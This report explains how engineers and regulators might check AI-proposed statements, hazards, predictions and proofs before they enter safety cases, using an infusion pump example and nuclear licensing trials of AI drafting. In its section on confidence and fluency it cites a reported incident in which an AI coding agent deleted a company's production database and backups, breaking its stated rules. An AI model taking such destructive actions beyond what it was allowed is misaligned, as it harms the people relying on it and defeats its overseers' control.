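# Verifying machine-proposed results before they support a safety case

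## What a safety case is, and where machine-proposed results enter it

A safety case (or assurance case) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that build or run reactors, aircraft, railways, oil platforms and medical devices write safety cases, and regulators or independent assessors read them before the system goes into service. Engineers now use AI systems in this work to draft documents, list hazards, predict how hardware will behave, and search for designs and proofs. A machine-proposed result is a statement, hazard, prediction, design or proof that an AI system has produced and nobody has yet checked by other means. A safety case may rely on such a result only when something other than the system that proposed it shows it to be true.

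*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators moved from prescribing measures to setting goals, on the view that developers and operators are best placed to decide how to meet them. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but also report criticisms of them. Critics find little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation, and the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted how they can become paperwork that does little for safety, a danger that has grown now that a language model can produce the paperwork in minutes.

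### Claims, evidence and the people who judge them

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of a test, measurement, analysis or inspection that bears on whether a claim is true. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims. The same three parts appear in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of pumps that deliver drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate.

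The maker writes the case and FDA staff judge it. Typically the maker wants clearance for a pump that differs somewhat from one already on the market, and has to show that the new pump is as safe and effective as the old one. FDA recommends using a safety case to show this, but a maker may take another route that satisfies the law. Reviewers also check the arguments against data from pumps already in service. Hospitals also read the case, or should. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that those who deploy a system want some idea of why it is safe and in what environment, and that a bare declaration of safety doesn't tell them either.

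A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. The FDA guidance lists hazards for infusion pumps, including air in the line, uncontrolled flow and occlusion (a blocked line), with causes such as a kinked tube or a drug that precipitates inside the tube. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from one to the other. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to refute every defeater, or accept it openly as a residual risk, before they call a case finished.

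Verification is checking that something meets its specification. Validation is checking that a model or system matches the real world well enough for its intended use. If a drug pump's specification allows ten minutes for a blockage alarm and the alarm sounds after nine, the pump passes verification, but a patient whose drug wears off in two minutes is still in danger. Aviation's record suggests that validation is harder. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft resulted from a failure of verification; the failures lie in requirements validation, where engineers ask whether the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where nobody had properly dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. If they are right, an AI-drafted hazard list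 deserves at least as much suspicion as an AI-written proof.

### A pump, a blocked line and sixty seconds

Take a drug infusion pump whose safety case claims that a blocked line raises an alarm within 60 seconds. The figure is invented for illustration; FDA treats time to occlusion alarm as one of the specifications that a maker states for its own device. Pumps commonly detect a blockage through pressure. The motor goes on pushing fluid into a line that no longer empties, the tubing stretches, the pressure climbs, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a set threshold. If the line takes up an extra volume V before that happens, and the pump delivers at a rate Q, the delay is roughly

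t = V / Q.

With V at 0.4 ml, the alarm comes after 48 seconds at 30 ml/h and after 24 minutes at 1 ml/h. IVTeam's *Infusion pump pressure sensing alarms*, which reproduces the abstract of a 2021 study by Doesburg and colleagues, reports that conventional threshold alarms can take up to two hours when the flow is 1 ml/h or less. The 60-second claim would be false of such a pump at low rates, so the case has to state the conditions under which the claim holds. For this pump, they are a flow of 30 ml/h or more, the maker's own tubing, and adult patients on a hospital ward.

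Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York that the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body, now maintains. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) a rectangle is a goal and holds a claim. A parallelogram is a strategy, a short note on how smaller claims support a larger one, and a circle is a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to its support, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The diagram may contain no loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. For the pump, one branch reads from the top down like this:

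- Goal 1: The pump is acceptably safe for adult ward patients at 30 ml/h and above. The context is the pump model, its tubing and the ward.
- Strategy: Argue over each hazard in turn, on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete.
- Goal 2: The risk to the patient from a blocked line is acceptably low. Goals 3 and 4 together support this.
- Goal 3: An alarm within 60 seconds leaves staff enough time to act. The solution is a clinical review of the drugs on the pump's label and of how quickly nurses respond.
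- Goal 4: A blocked line raises an alarm within 60 seconds.
- Goal 5, which supports Goal 4: On the bench, every sample pump sounded its alarm within 60 seconds after a technician clamped the line. The solution is the bench test report.

IEC (2012), the International Electrotechnical Commission's infusion pump standard, includes a test apparatus for the bench test, which determines the occlusion alarm threshold. FDA expects the report of such a test to give the requirement under test, how the tested unit relates to the finished product, the acceptance criteria, the method and the results. FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, so the assumption beside the strategy should soon have such an argument to support it.

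The step from Goal 5 to Goal 4 relies on more assumptions than it seems to. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim (what happened in the test) from a useful one (what the case needs), and they want a stated theory to connect the two. Here the theory would have to justify at least two assumptions: that a clamp on a bench behaves like a kink under a patient's arm, and that the sample pumps resemble the ones the maker will sell.

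Infiltration, in which the needle slips and the drug runs into the tissue beside the vein, provides a ready example of a defeater. ECRI's *Infusion Pump Occlusion Alarms Cannot Detect Infiltrations* (2015), a hazard report from a US patient-safety organisation, warns that the pressure then typically stays far below the alarm threshold. Goal 4 still holds, because the line is not blocked. But this defeats the common belief that the same alarm will sound whenever the drug stops reaching the vein, so infiltration needs its own branch of the argument. The current version of GSN lets a reviewer draw such a challenge and put a cross on whatever it defeats, though SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument does not establish whether it is true.

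### Where an AI system can supply a result

A machine-proposed result can enter this argument as a fact in a document, as a hazard or a step of the argument, as a prediction of physical behaviour, or as a design or proof. Each kind needs a different check because different evidence could show it to be wrong.

A language model drafts the summary of the bench report and writes that all twenty pumps sounded their alarms in under 52 seconds. This sentence describes what the test log recorded, so it is false if the log has entries for only nineteen pumps, if it shows a run of 63 seconds, or if there is no such log. The pump itself may still work perfectly.

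Proposed hazards are harder to check. A model asked what could keep the alarm silent might list a failed sensor, a wrongly set threshold and a dead speaker, all of which are in FDA's tables. Engineers can strike out a proposed hazard if analysis or a test shows that the condition cannot arise in this pump, or cannot lead to harm when it does. It is harder to show that the list is complete, because one omitted hazard makes that claim false and inspecting the list will not reveal the omission. Makers have to look for missing hazards elsewhere, and FDA points them to recall databases, customer complaints and the published literature on similar pumps. A proposed step of the argument fails if there is one case in which the smaller claims all hold and the larger one does not. Infiltration is a counterexample to the step from "the occlusion alarm works" to "staff will know when the drug stops".

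When a prediction and a bench measurement disagree, the measurement takes precedence. Suppose the maker wants to switch to softer tubing and uses a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slower simulation or experiment, to predict how long the alarm will take. The prediction is 48 seconds, but a reference measurement, meaning one of known uncertainty, gives 71 seconds because the softer tube stretches further before the pressure builds. How large an error the maker can tolerate depends on the context of use, which is the specific question the model is used to answer and the role its output plays in the decision.

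An AI system might also propose a new alarm rule based on how fast the pressure rises instead of whether it has reached a threshold, or a proof that the pump's software never silences an alarm before a nurse acknowledges it. The alarm design fails if a built sample misses its specification, and the proof fails if a proof checker, a simple program that goes through it step by step, rejects a step. A proof that passes can still fail to apply to the real pump. If the theorem assumes that the sensor never sticks, the checker will accept the proof, and only someone who knows how sensors fail will notice that the assumption is false.

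### Why confidence and fluency do not count

Suppose the surrogate's 48 seconds arrives with a stated confidence of 97 per cent, and a language model adds a page of plausible physics. It is tempting to file both as support. Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how much it adds to prior belief in a claim, and by whether it would support the opposite claim as well. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

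Suppose the engineers start at odds of 4 to 1 that the alarm is fast enough. If the design passes a bench test that good designs pass 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 5 per cent, the odds are multiplied by 19, to 76 to 1. If the language model would write an equally fluent page about tubing that makes the alarm late, its page multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them at 4 to 1. A stated confidence of 97 per cent could raise the odds, but only if somebody had checked how often answers marked 97 per cent turned out right on questions of the same kind, and the record of those checks would then be the evidence.

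The FDA accepts expert opinion as evidence, but a model's capability alone does not give its output the same weight. An expert's opinion draws its weight from training, a history of judgements that others could compare with outcomes, and a name that stays attached if the judgement proves wrong. A model could acquire such a history, but not by writing well. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026), a talk from the British assurance consultancy Adelard, includes confabulation, sycophancy and apparent omniscience among the failure modes of language models, and cites an incident from April 2026. According to Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups and, when asked, wrote a list of the safety rules it had violated. This is one founder's account of one failure, but it is a fair warning to anyone who plans to have a model confirm its own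 result, since the agent could state the rules correctly and had still broken them.

British nuclear practice, as Stroud presents it from slides by the operator EDF, requires the justification for complex technology such as software to have two legs, the quality of the manufacturer's own process and independent confidence-building work by others. Nobody may claim the same technique for both. Using a model to confirm a result it proposed would count the same model toward both legs.

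### True, but not admissible

A true result does not belong in a safety case unless there are grounds for confidence in it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on assurance, which Stroud quotes, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. This requirement matters when judging how much a test result covers.

Suppose the AI-designed alarm rule passes every bench run at 30 ml/h and nobody can explain why it works. For the ordinary threshold alarm, the delay t = V / Q shrinks as the flow rate Q rises, so a pass at 30 ml/h also supports the claim at 60 and 120 ml/h. Without a comparable account of the new rule, the runs at 30 ml/h support a claim only about that rate. FDA asks makers who test only representative configurations to describe how the data bear on the untested ones, which this maker cannot do. The rule may well work at 120 ml/h, but the maker cannot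 claim this in the safety case until someone tests the rule at that rate or finds out why it works.

Stroud concludes that confidence requires understanding. That seems right if it means understanding why the claim holds, but too strong if it means following how the AI system arrived at it. An unreadable proof is admissible if a trusted checker accepts it and the theorem is the one the safety case needs. An opaque design is also admissible for the conditions that tests cover in full. In both cases, a reviewer can justify the claim from something already established, without relying on the AI system.

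### AI in the device and AI in the paperwork

Stroud asks how confident a regulator should be in assurances about AI and, separately, in assurances that AI generates. If the pump's alarm is a trained neural network, the maker has to assure AI inside the device, and much of the argument will concern matters such as whether the training and test data suit the task. Habli and colleagues wrote their BIG argument for systems that contain AI. If the pump instead has a plain pressure threshold but a language model drafted its hazard list, the pump itself contains no AI, and the model's mistakes can harm a patient only through a safety case that reviewers accepted.

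The rest of this report is about checking AI output that engineers use to assure a device, whether or not the device contains AI. It discusses the rules for assuring AI systems where they determine what counts as evidence. Sometimes a maker must both check AI output and assure a device that contains AI. For example, if an AI system proposes a neural network as the pump's new alarm rule, the maker has to check that design, and if the maker adopts it, the pump will contain AI.

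## Tracing generated statements to engineering records

When a language model writes that all twenty pumps sounded their alarms in under 52 seconds, a reviewer can check the sentence against the test log. Tracing means doing this for every factual statement in a generated document. It needs no new experiment, but a document may contain a great many statements to trace. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff spent more than 250,000 hours reviewing NuScale's small reactor and went through about two million pages. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) puts NuScale's licensing at seven years and $500 million, whereas a presidential order now allows 18 months. The nuclear industry therefore has strong reasons to try AI drafting, and the US Department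 of Energy's (DOE) Idaho National Laboratory has published detailed accounts of two trials of it.

### From source passage to reviewer's decision

*From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, describes a system that drafts the safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The source material was about 140 documents, some of them scans. Software splits each document into passages at its headings, so that a paragraph on coolant flow stays whole. It labels each passage with the document's name, the page, the section and a content hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A register marks every document as active, superseded or general guidance, and the system searches superseded documents only when the active ones do not contain enough information.

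For each section of the report the system searches the passages by meaning and again by keyword, which is better at finding an exact regulation number. It then merges the two ranked lists:

score = 1.0 / (61 + rank by meaning) + 1.5 / (61 + rank by keyword),

where ranks count from zero. A passage that comes tenth in both lists scores 0.036 and beats one that tops the keyword list but is missing from the other, which scores 0.025. The language model receives only the winning passages, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. Its instructions are to cite a passage for each factual claim and to insert a gap marker wherever the passages do not cover a required topic.

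A checker then has to split the generated text into separate statements. In the sentence "All twenty pumps, running at 30 ml/h on the maker's own tubing, sounded their alarms in under 52 seconds," the number of pumps, the flow rate, the tubing and the slowest time could each be wrong, so the checker needs four statements. Mandelli and colleagues' system works on whole sentences, so a citation that supports only three of the four facts would look complete.

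The system matches a sentence to a record by calculating the sentence's cosine similarity to every retrieved passage, and it flags the sentence if the highest score is below 0.30. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that represent the texts, and it mostly shows whether they share a subject. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog", which score as very similar under a simple version of the measure based on word counts. The Idaho system uses learned representations, which capture more of the meaning, but a sentence with one wrong digit will still closely resemble its source.

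Values therefore need a separate comparison that includes units and conditions. A flow of 30 ml/h in the draft agrees with 0.5 ml/min in the log, but a program that compares characters will report a conflict. Mandelli and colleagues admit that their program would report one between 500 psi and 3.45 MPa. These false alarms take a reviewer a minute to resolve. It is more dangerous when numbers agree but belong to different conditions. Lybeck and colleagues asked an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model three times for the stiffness of Inconel 690, a reactor alloy, and got 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. None of the answers mentioned temperature, although the published value falls from 211 at room temperature to 125.5 at 2,000 °F.

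The reviewer receives the flagged sentences, gap markers and conflicting values, opens the cited passages, and records a decision on each item. A second language model can check the flagged sentences beforehand. The reviewer can use its verdicts to decide where to focus, but should not approve a statement on the basis of a verdict alone, especially if the same model wrote the draft.

In the trial, the system drafted 47 sections in about 90 minutes. It left 201 gap markers in 28 of them, which Mandelli and colleagues consider a success because a human author might have written around the missing facts. They also report four critical factual errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the AGN-201M runs on low-enriched uranium, because the search had retrieved general NRC guidance for other reactor types. A similarity check would probably have passed that sentence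 because it had a source, even though the source was the wrong one. After the team adjusted its templates and redrafted nine sections, it found no remaining unsupported claims, but the paper reports no independent expert review of the finished text.

### One chapter, three models

Unlike the AGN-201M, the reactor in Idaho's other trial was hypothetical. It was a gas-cooled reactor inside DOME, a real test building for reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had Microsoft's permitting tool draft the opening chapter of the preliminary safety analysis from design descriptions, hazard evaluations and engineering calculations. This chapter describes the plant and outlines its safety case. The tool ran on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, because the government cloud did not yet offer models newer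 than the GPT-4 series.

The team also gave the prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to two newer chatbots, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026). The team scored the three drafts of that section from 1 (poor, with significant errors or omissions) to 5 (excellent).

| Measure | Microsoft tool | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
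| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The clearest error concerned how much gas the containment building may leak under a test pressure of 10 psi above atmospheric. The design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The Microsoft tool's draft gave it as 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. A building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would exceed the real limit but meet the one in the draft. The mistake is easy to see when the two numbers are compared, but the wording of the draft gave no sign of it.

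ChatGPT gave the correct leak rate but scored only 2 for traceability. It listed its source documents at the end without linking any statement to a section, so a reviewer would have had to search for each fact. Claude cited a document and section number for each technical statement. Without traceable statements, a correct draft takes nearly as long to check as a wrong one.

These scores come from the team's own reading of one section, and the drafts differed in the software around the model as well as in the model. The weakest draft came from a model a year and a half older than the other two, so it is poor evidence of what current models do. Claude's row of fives is not an error rate. In *AI For Permitting*, a joint Microsoft and Idaho presentation to the NRC, Lacich included a plan to quantify error rates, but the case study gives only scores and comments.

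The team changed the Microsoft tool's retrieval settings one at a time, using the same section. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Setting | Baseline | Also tried | Effect on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage size | 1,200 | 300, 600, 1,800, 2,400 | Most technical detail at 600; near-verbatim repetition at 2,400 |
| Overlap between passages | 180 | 0, 60, 120, 240, 360 | Later structures missing at 0; looping at 360 |
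| Neighbouring passages added | 1 | 0, 2 | Generic at 0; placeholders for missing dimensions at 2 |
| Passages per document | 4 | 1, 2, 6, 8 | Generic at 1; more subsystem detail at 8, but with an unfilled facility name |
| Minimum relevance | 80% | 20%, 40%, 60%, 100% | Plausible features without a clear source at 20%; wind and snow loads missing at 100% |

Only the neighbouring-passage test had repeat runs, three for each variation. The same prompt can produce different text each time, so some of these effects may be due to chance. The relevance results still suggest that a strict filter keeps out invented features but can also keep out real loads that the building has to withstand.

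Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. It described emergency core cooling and boric acid control, which this design did not have because they belong to other kinds of reactor. It gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, thirty times what DOME can host. The analysts also complained of padding, missing numbers, and leftover prompts and conversations between the tool's AI agents. Some of these problems did not come from the model. The tool could not read tables or images in its sources, its function for checking one section against another was not working, and engineers had not yet settled several values for the hypothetical reactor. A newer model would presumably write a better chapter, but it could not trace those values until engineers settled them.

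Even so, the analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about 50 per cent of the time needed to write the analysis. Sinha Roy and colleagues go too far when they later call this saving "demonstrated", because nobody timed one group writing from scratch and another correcting the draft. Their more demanding 2025 plan called for independent analysts to compare the AI draft with DOME's approved safety analysis, and for DOE staff to give a later version a mock review. The team chose a new template that did not correspond to the approved document, and the results include no mock review.

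### 208 pages in a day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) announced a larger demonstration. Gordian, a tool from the New York company Everstar, turned the preliminary safety analysis of Idaho's generic gas reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application in one day. The pages made up the fifth chapter, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). DOE says a team usually takes four to six weeks, but no team did the same job for comparison.

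DOE reports that an expert evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, though Everstar (2026) refers to "expert reviewers". A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found the output consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. The spokesperson added that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Tracing can miss this mistake because both numbers are in the records with the right units. For example, a statement that gave a pump's alarm pressure as its normal operating pressure could still cite a record containing that number.

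DOE's announcement does not say how many errors there were or how many of the citations the expert opened. A reviewing agent and a scheme for grading the tool's performance were still to come. The exercise also did not test whether the NRC would accept such a chapter, since the reactor is generic and nobody was applying to build it.

The NRC's response so far has been friendly but general, and it does not specify how much tracing an AI-drafted application needs. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* names the NRC as a collaborator, which DOE's announcement does not, and quotes Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, as saying of AI outputs that "we're always validating". DOE wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. NRC staff already have an AI assistant that they can use to check whether an application addresses the required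 elements. Companies are moving ahead without a ruling on tracing. NuScale Power (2026) has announced that it is extending Gordian across its licensing and quality assurance work after a pilot, from which it reports efficiency gains but gives no figures.

### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, Guerra and Khlaaf object to using language models to write licensing documents at all. They argue that the purpose of these documents is for the people responsible for a risk to understand and control it. A language model can produce convincing text with subtle errors and omissions, and reviewers tend to trust it. They expect that checking such text properly would take longer than writing it. They cite a review by NASA researchers who found no substantiated evidence that language models can suitably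 generate safety arguments. AI Now has since called for a ban, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

Part of their evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, but those models answered from memory, whereas the nuclear tools work from retrieved documents. Retrieval did not prevent the wrong leak rate or the wrong fuel, however, so subtle errors remain a concern.

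The developers have answered in general terms, without addressing AI Now. DOE says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Its spokesperson attributed the gaps in the Everstar chapter to incomplete source documents and counted the tool's ability to find such gaps as an advantage. Mandelli and colleagues concede that no system can guarantee that a draft will be free of unsupported text, and they aim to make the doubtful parts visible. That is a reasonable answer for errors that the system flags, but it does little about errors in sentences it does not flag.

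AI Now's prediction and Idaho's estimate contradict each other about time, and neither side has measured it. A fair trial would have some analysts write a chapter and others correct an AI draft containing known errors, then compare the hours spent and the errors left. The point about understanding would remain even if correcting the draft was faster and left fewer errors. Sinha Roy and colleagues mention as a benefit that the people who produced their chapter were not nuclear safety specialists. Guerra and Khlaaf would see that as the problem, and they seem to be right wherever the analyst who signs the document has only read it. Opening the sources behind each statement teaches the analyst some of what an author learns by writing, but it also takes up some of the time saved.

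### Keeping the source attached

Medical device makers face the further difficulty of having to update their safety files whenever a device changes. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for this. The work, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, follows a review of 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. The format's unit is the "source-linked safety item", a single candidate statement kept with its evidence and history.

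In the worked example, the maker of an infusion pump changes the software that detects a blocked line. The model generates the statement that a delayed alarm may lead to continued under-infusion without a timely clinical response. This statement is linked to the software requirement for alarm timing, an earlier failure analysis, the test of alarm delay and a complaint about a late alarm. The item also lists the assumption that staff rely on the alarm as their main signal of a blockage, and it is flagged for weak evidence at low flow and as a possible duplicate. The reviewer merges it with an existing entry and records the reason, which is that the old entry covers blockage but the timing change adds a new cause. If the software requirement changes again, the system should use the links to find this item and send it back for review.

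The assumption field is the most useful addition to plain citation. A sentence about under-infusion can match all its sources and still depend on an assumption about nurses that none of them supports. A reviewer is more likely to question that assumption if it is listed separately.

The framework is a proposal and has no results yet. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to compare it with prompting alone and with ordinary retrieval, using device cases that are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Their measures include the share of unsupported claims and the time experts spend on review. They would not consider the framework a success if it only generated a longer list of hazards. Until they run the comparison, nobody knows whether filling in and reading so many fields saves a device maker any work.

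### When the record is the weak point

All of these methods compare a statement with a record, so they can be no more reliable than the record. In the AGN-201M trial, two chapters disagreed about the reactor's rated power because one source cited a design limit from before a licence amendment. The system detected this disagreement, but it would have found no conflict if both chapters had used the old limit.

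Claude's draft for Idaho may contain a subtler case. It described a reactor protection system with two-out-of-four voting, in which any two of four channels can shut the reactor down, but listed only three channels, A, B and C. Unless a fourth channel went unmentioned, either the draft or the design documents behind it are wrong. This passage was the example for a score of 5. If the documents are inconsistent, a checker could match both the voting scheme and the channel list to a source and pass them despite the contradiction.

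A record may also contain only an expectation. DOE's announcement of the Everstar demonstration cites a recent study for the claim that AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review by as much as 50 per cent. Nearly the same sentence is in the abstract of the 2025 plan by Sinha Roy and colleagues. The citation is accurate, but the plan only describes how to run a test and contains no measurements of writing or review time.

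In the pump example, a reviewer can trace "under 52 seconds" back to a measurement and record that the trail reaches one. (The figures are again invented.) The citation leads to a row in the bench report: pump 14, 30 ml/h, 51.8 seconds, the slowest of the twenty. An engineer calculated the 51.8 seconds from two entries in the test log, 10:42:07.2, when the technician closed the clamp, and 10:42:59.0, when the alarm sounded. The log identifies the pump's serial number, its software version, the batch of tubing and the timer, and the timer has a calibration certificate.

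The same summary might also give a typical delay of 48 seconds, citing a design calculation that divides 0.4 ml by 30 ml/h. The value, unit and flow rate all match the calculation, but nobody has measured the delay by clamping a line. A reviewer can therefore accept the sentence as a report of a calculation, but not as evidence that a blocked line raises an alarm within 60 seconds. For each statement, the reviewer should note what kind of record it rests on, as well as whether the two agree.

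The recorded delay of 51.8 seconds could also be out of date or wrong. If the maker has since changed the alarm software, the figure applies to a version of the pump that is no longer sold. If the timer lost one second in every five, the true delay was about 65 seconds and the pump failed its test. The summary, the report and the log would still match, so someone would have to check the timer or repeat the test to find the error.

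## Checking machine-drafted hazards and arguments

A reviewer can check a sentence about a bench test against the test log, but has no such record for checking a list of hazards. Suppose a language model lists 30 hazards for the infusion pump. Engineers can work out the list's precision, the share of its entries that are real hazards, by striking out those that do not apply to this pump. They can't work out its recall, the share of the pump's real hazards that are on the list, because that requires the complete set of hazards, which they are using the model to help find.

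Defeaters raise the same difficulty, since reviewers can judge each doubt a model proposes but cannot see the doubts nobody proposed. Most studies therefore compare the model's list with one that experts wrote. This measures how well the model reproduces the experts' work, but it cannot reveal a hazard that both missed.

### Two ways of looking for hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a device's components one at a time and work out how each could fail and what would follow. The pump's pressure sensor, for example, could stick at a low reading. The software would then not detect the rise in pressure behind a blockage, so the alarm would not sound and the patient would go without the drug.

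Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. They map who or what controls each part of the system, then ask when each command would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe if it is not given, if giving it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Suppose a nurse straightens a kinked infusion line while the tubing is still under pressure. The 0.4 ml held in the stretched tubing flows into the patient almost at once, which at 30 ml/h is 48 seconds' worth of the drug. Because no component has failed, an analysis of component failures could easily miss this surge.

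Both methods are tedious and produce long tables, so researchers have been quick to try language models on them. The review by Gangopadhyay and colleagues at Fraunhofer, last updated in May 2026, sorts its 90 papers by safety task and main technique. In the table, fault tree analysis means working backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and HARA is the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment.

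| Task | Discussion only | Fine-tuning | Document retrieval | Knowledge graph | Prompting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| HARA | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 16 |
| Assurance cases and defeaters | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Fault tree analysis | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| STPA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| General safety analysis | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| All | 26 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 38 | 90 |

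More than a quarter of the papers discuss the idea without a full implementation, and the largest group relies mainly on prompting. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite only three papers that deal directly with medical devices. Recurring faults in the prompting studies include missed rare hazards, duplicates and entries too generic to act on.

One remedy is to stop the model from skipping cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model must fill each slot with a specific hazard or explain why none applies, which Tetteh and colleagues call "completeness by construction". With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. This method guarantees a full table, but the model itself lists the controllers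 and commands in an earlier step, with no slots to guide it. If it leaves out the nurse, the tool creates no slots for the nurse's actions, and the finished table will look complete even though it omits the surge of drug.

### 3,000 records from the car industry

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind of work, uses 3,000 anonymised HARA records that certified engineers wrote in workshops on industrial projects. All the records concern one malfunction, unintended drive force in a car, at varying speeds and in varying traffic and weather. Nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, first had to describe the hazardous event, its physical consequence and the people at risk. They then had to rate how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and how well the people involved could control the event. A table in the car-safety standard ISO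 26262 converts these ratings into an integrity level. Level D requires the most rigorous development and level A the least, while QM means that ordinary quality management is enough.

The models rated risk badly. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 score for the integrity level, 0.261 out of a possible 1. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each level and then averages over the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. GPT-5.5 chose the correct level for 41.5 per cent of the records.

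Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous error, rating a level A to C case as QM, more common. Averaged over the nine models, the share of these cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent, and for level C, the highest in these records, from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. A team that accepted those ratings would drop safety requirements that the car needs. Overall accuracy can hide this error, because the records lean heavily towards QM and a model that answers QM more often will be right more often. One of the Qwen models improved its accuracy from 23.7 to 53.3 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning.

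Wu and colleagues conclude that current models suit hazard exploration and documentation better than risk assessment, but the scores for the models' hazard descriptions are less encouraging than this conclusion suggests. When each model saw three worked examples and answered directly, it scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for getting the chain of causes right in the given scenario was 0.200. Even if a description correctly names the people at risk, a wrong cause could lead engineers to fix the wrong part.

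The benchmark's questions also state the failure and the resulting hazard. They therefore test whether a model can work out the consequences of unintended drive force, but not whether the model would have thought of unintended drive force without being told.

### Arguments and the doubts about them

Much of the evidence on machine-drafted arguments comes from older models. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill in templates from earlier successful safety cases. The models could follow the templates but struggled with some of the relationships between elements, and the team judged that they fell short of human experts.

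Language models seem better suited to proposing defeaters. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and their co-authors (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. They took 61 claims with 103 known defeaters from the safety case for the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Another 6 claims, with 20 known defeaters, came from a safety case the team had written for a drone's battery. Two of the researchers compared the model's answers with the known defeaters. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15 per cent.

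Many of the 17 defeaters the model missed were doubts about an unstated assumption behind a claim. One collider claim depended on a certain 10 MHz signal being the right one to monitor. The analysts asked what would happen if a similar signal came from somewhere else, a question missing from the model's output. In the pump's safety case, infiltration is a defeater of this type because it casts doubt on the unstated assumption that the pressure will rise whenever the drug stops reaching the vein.

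When asked for more defeaters for the drone, GPT-3.5 gave the team five that were plausible and that they hadn't thought of. One was that the drone might drain its battery dodging birds, which do attack drones. The team also found that the model could produce redundant or far-fetched defeaters, such as ones about budget constraints.

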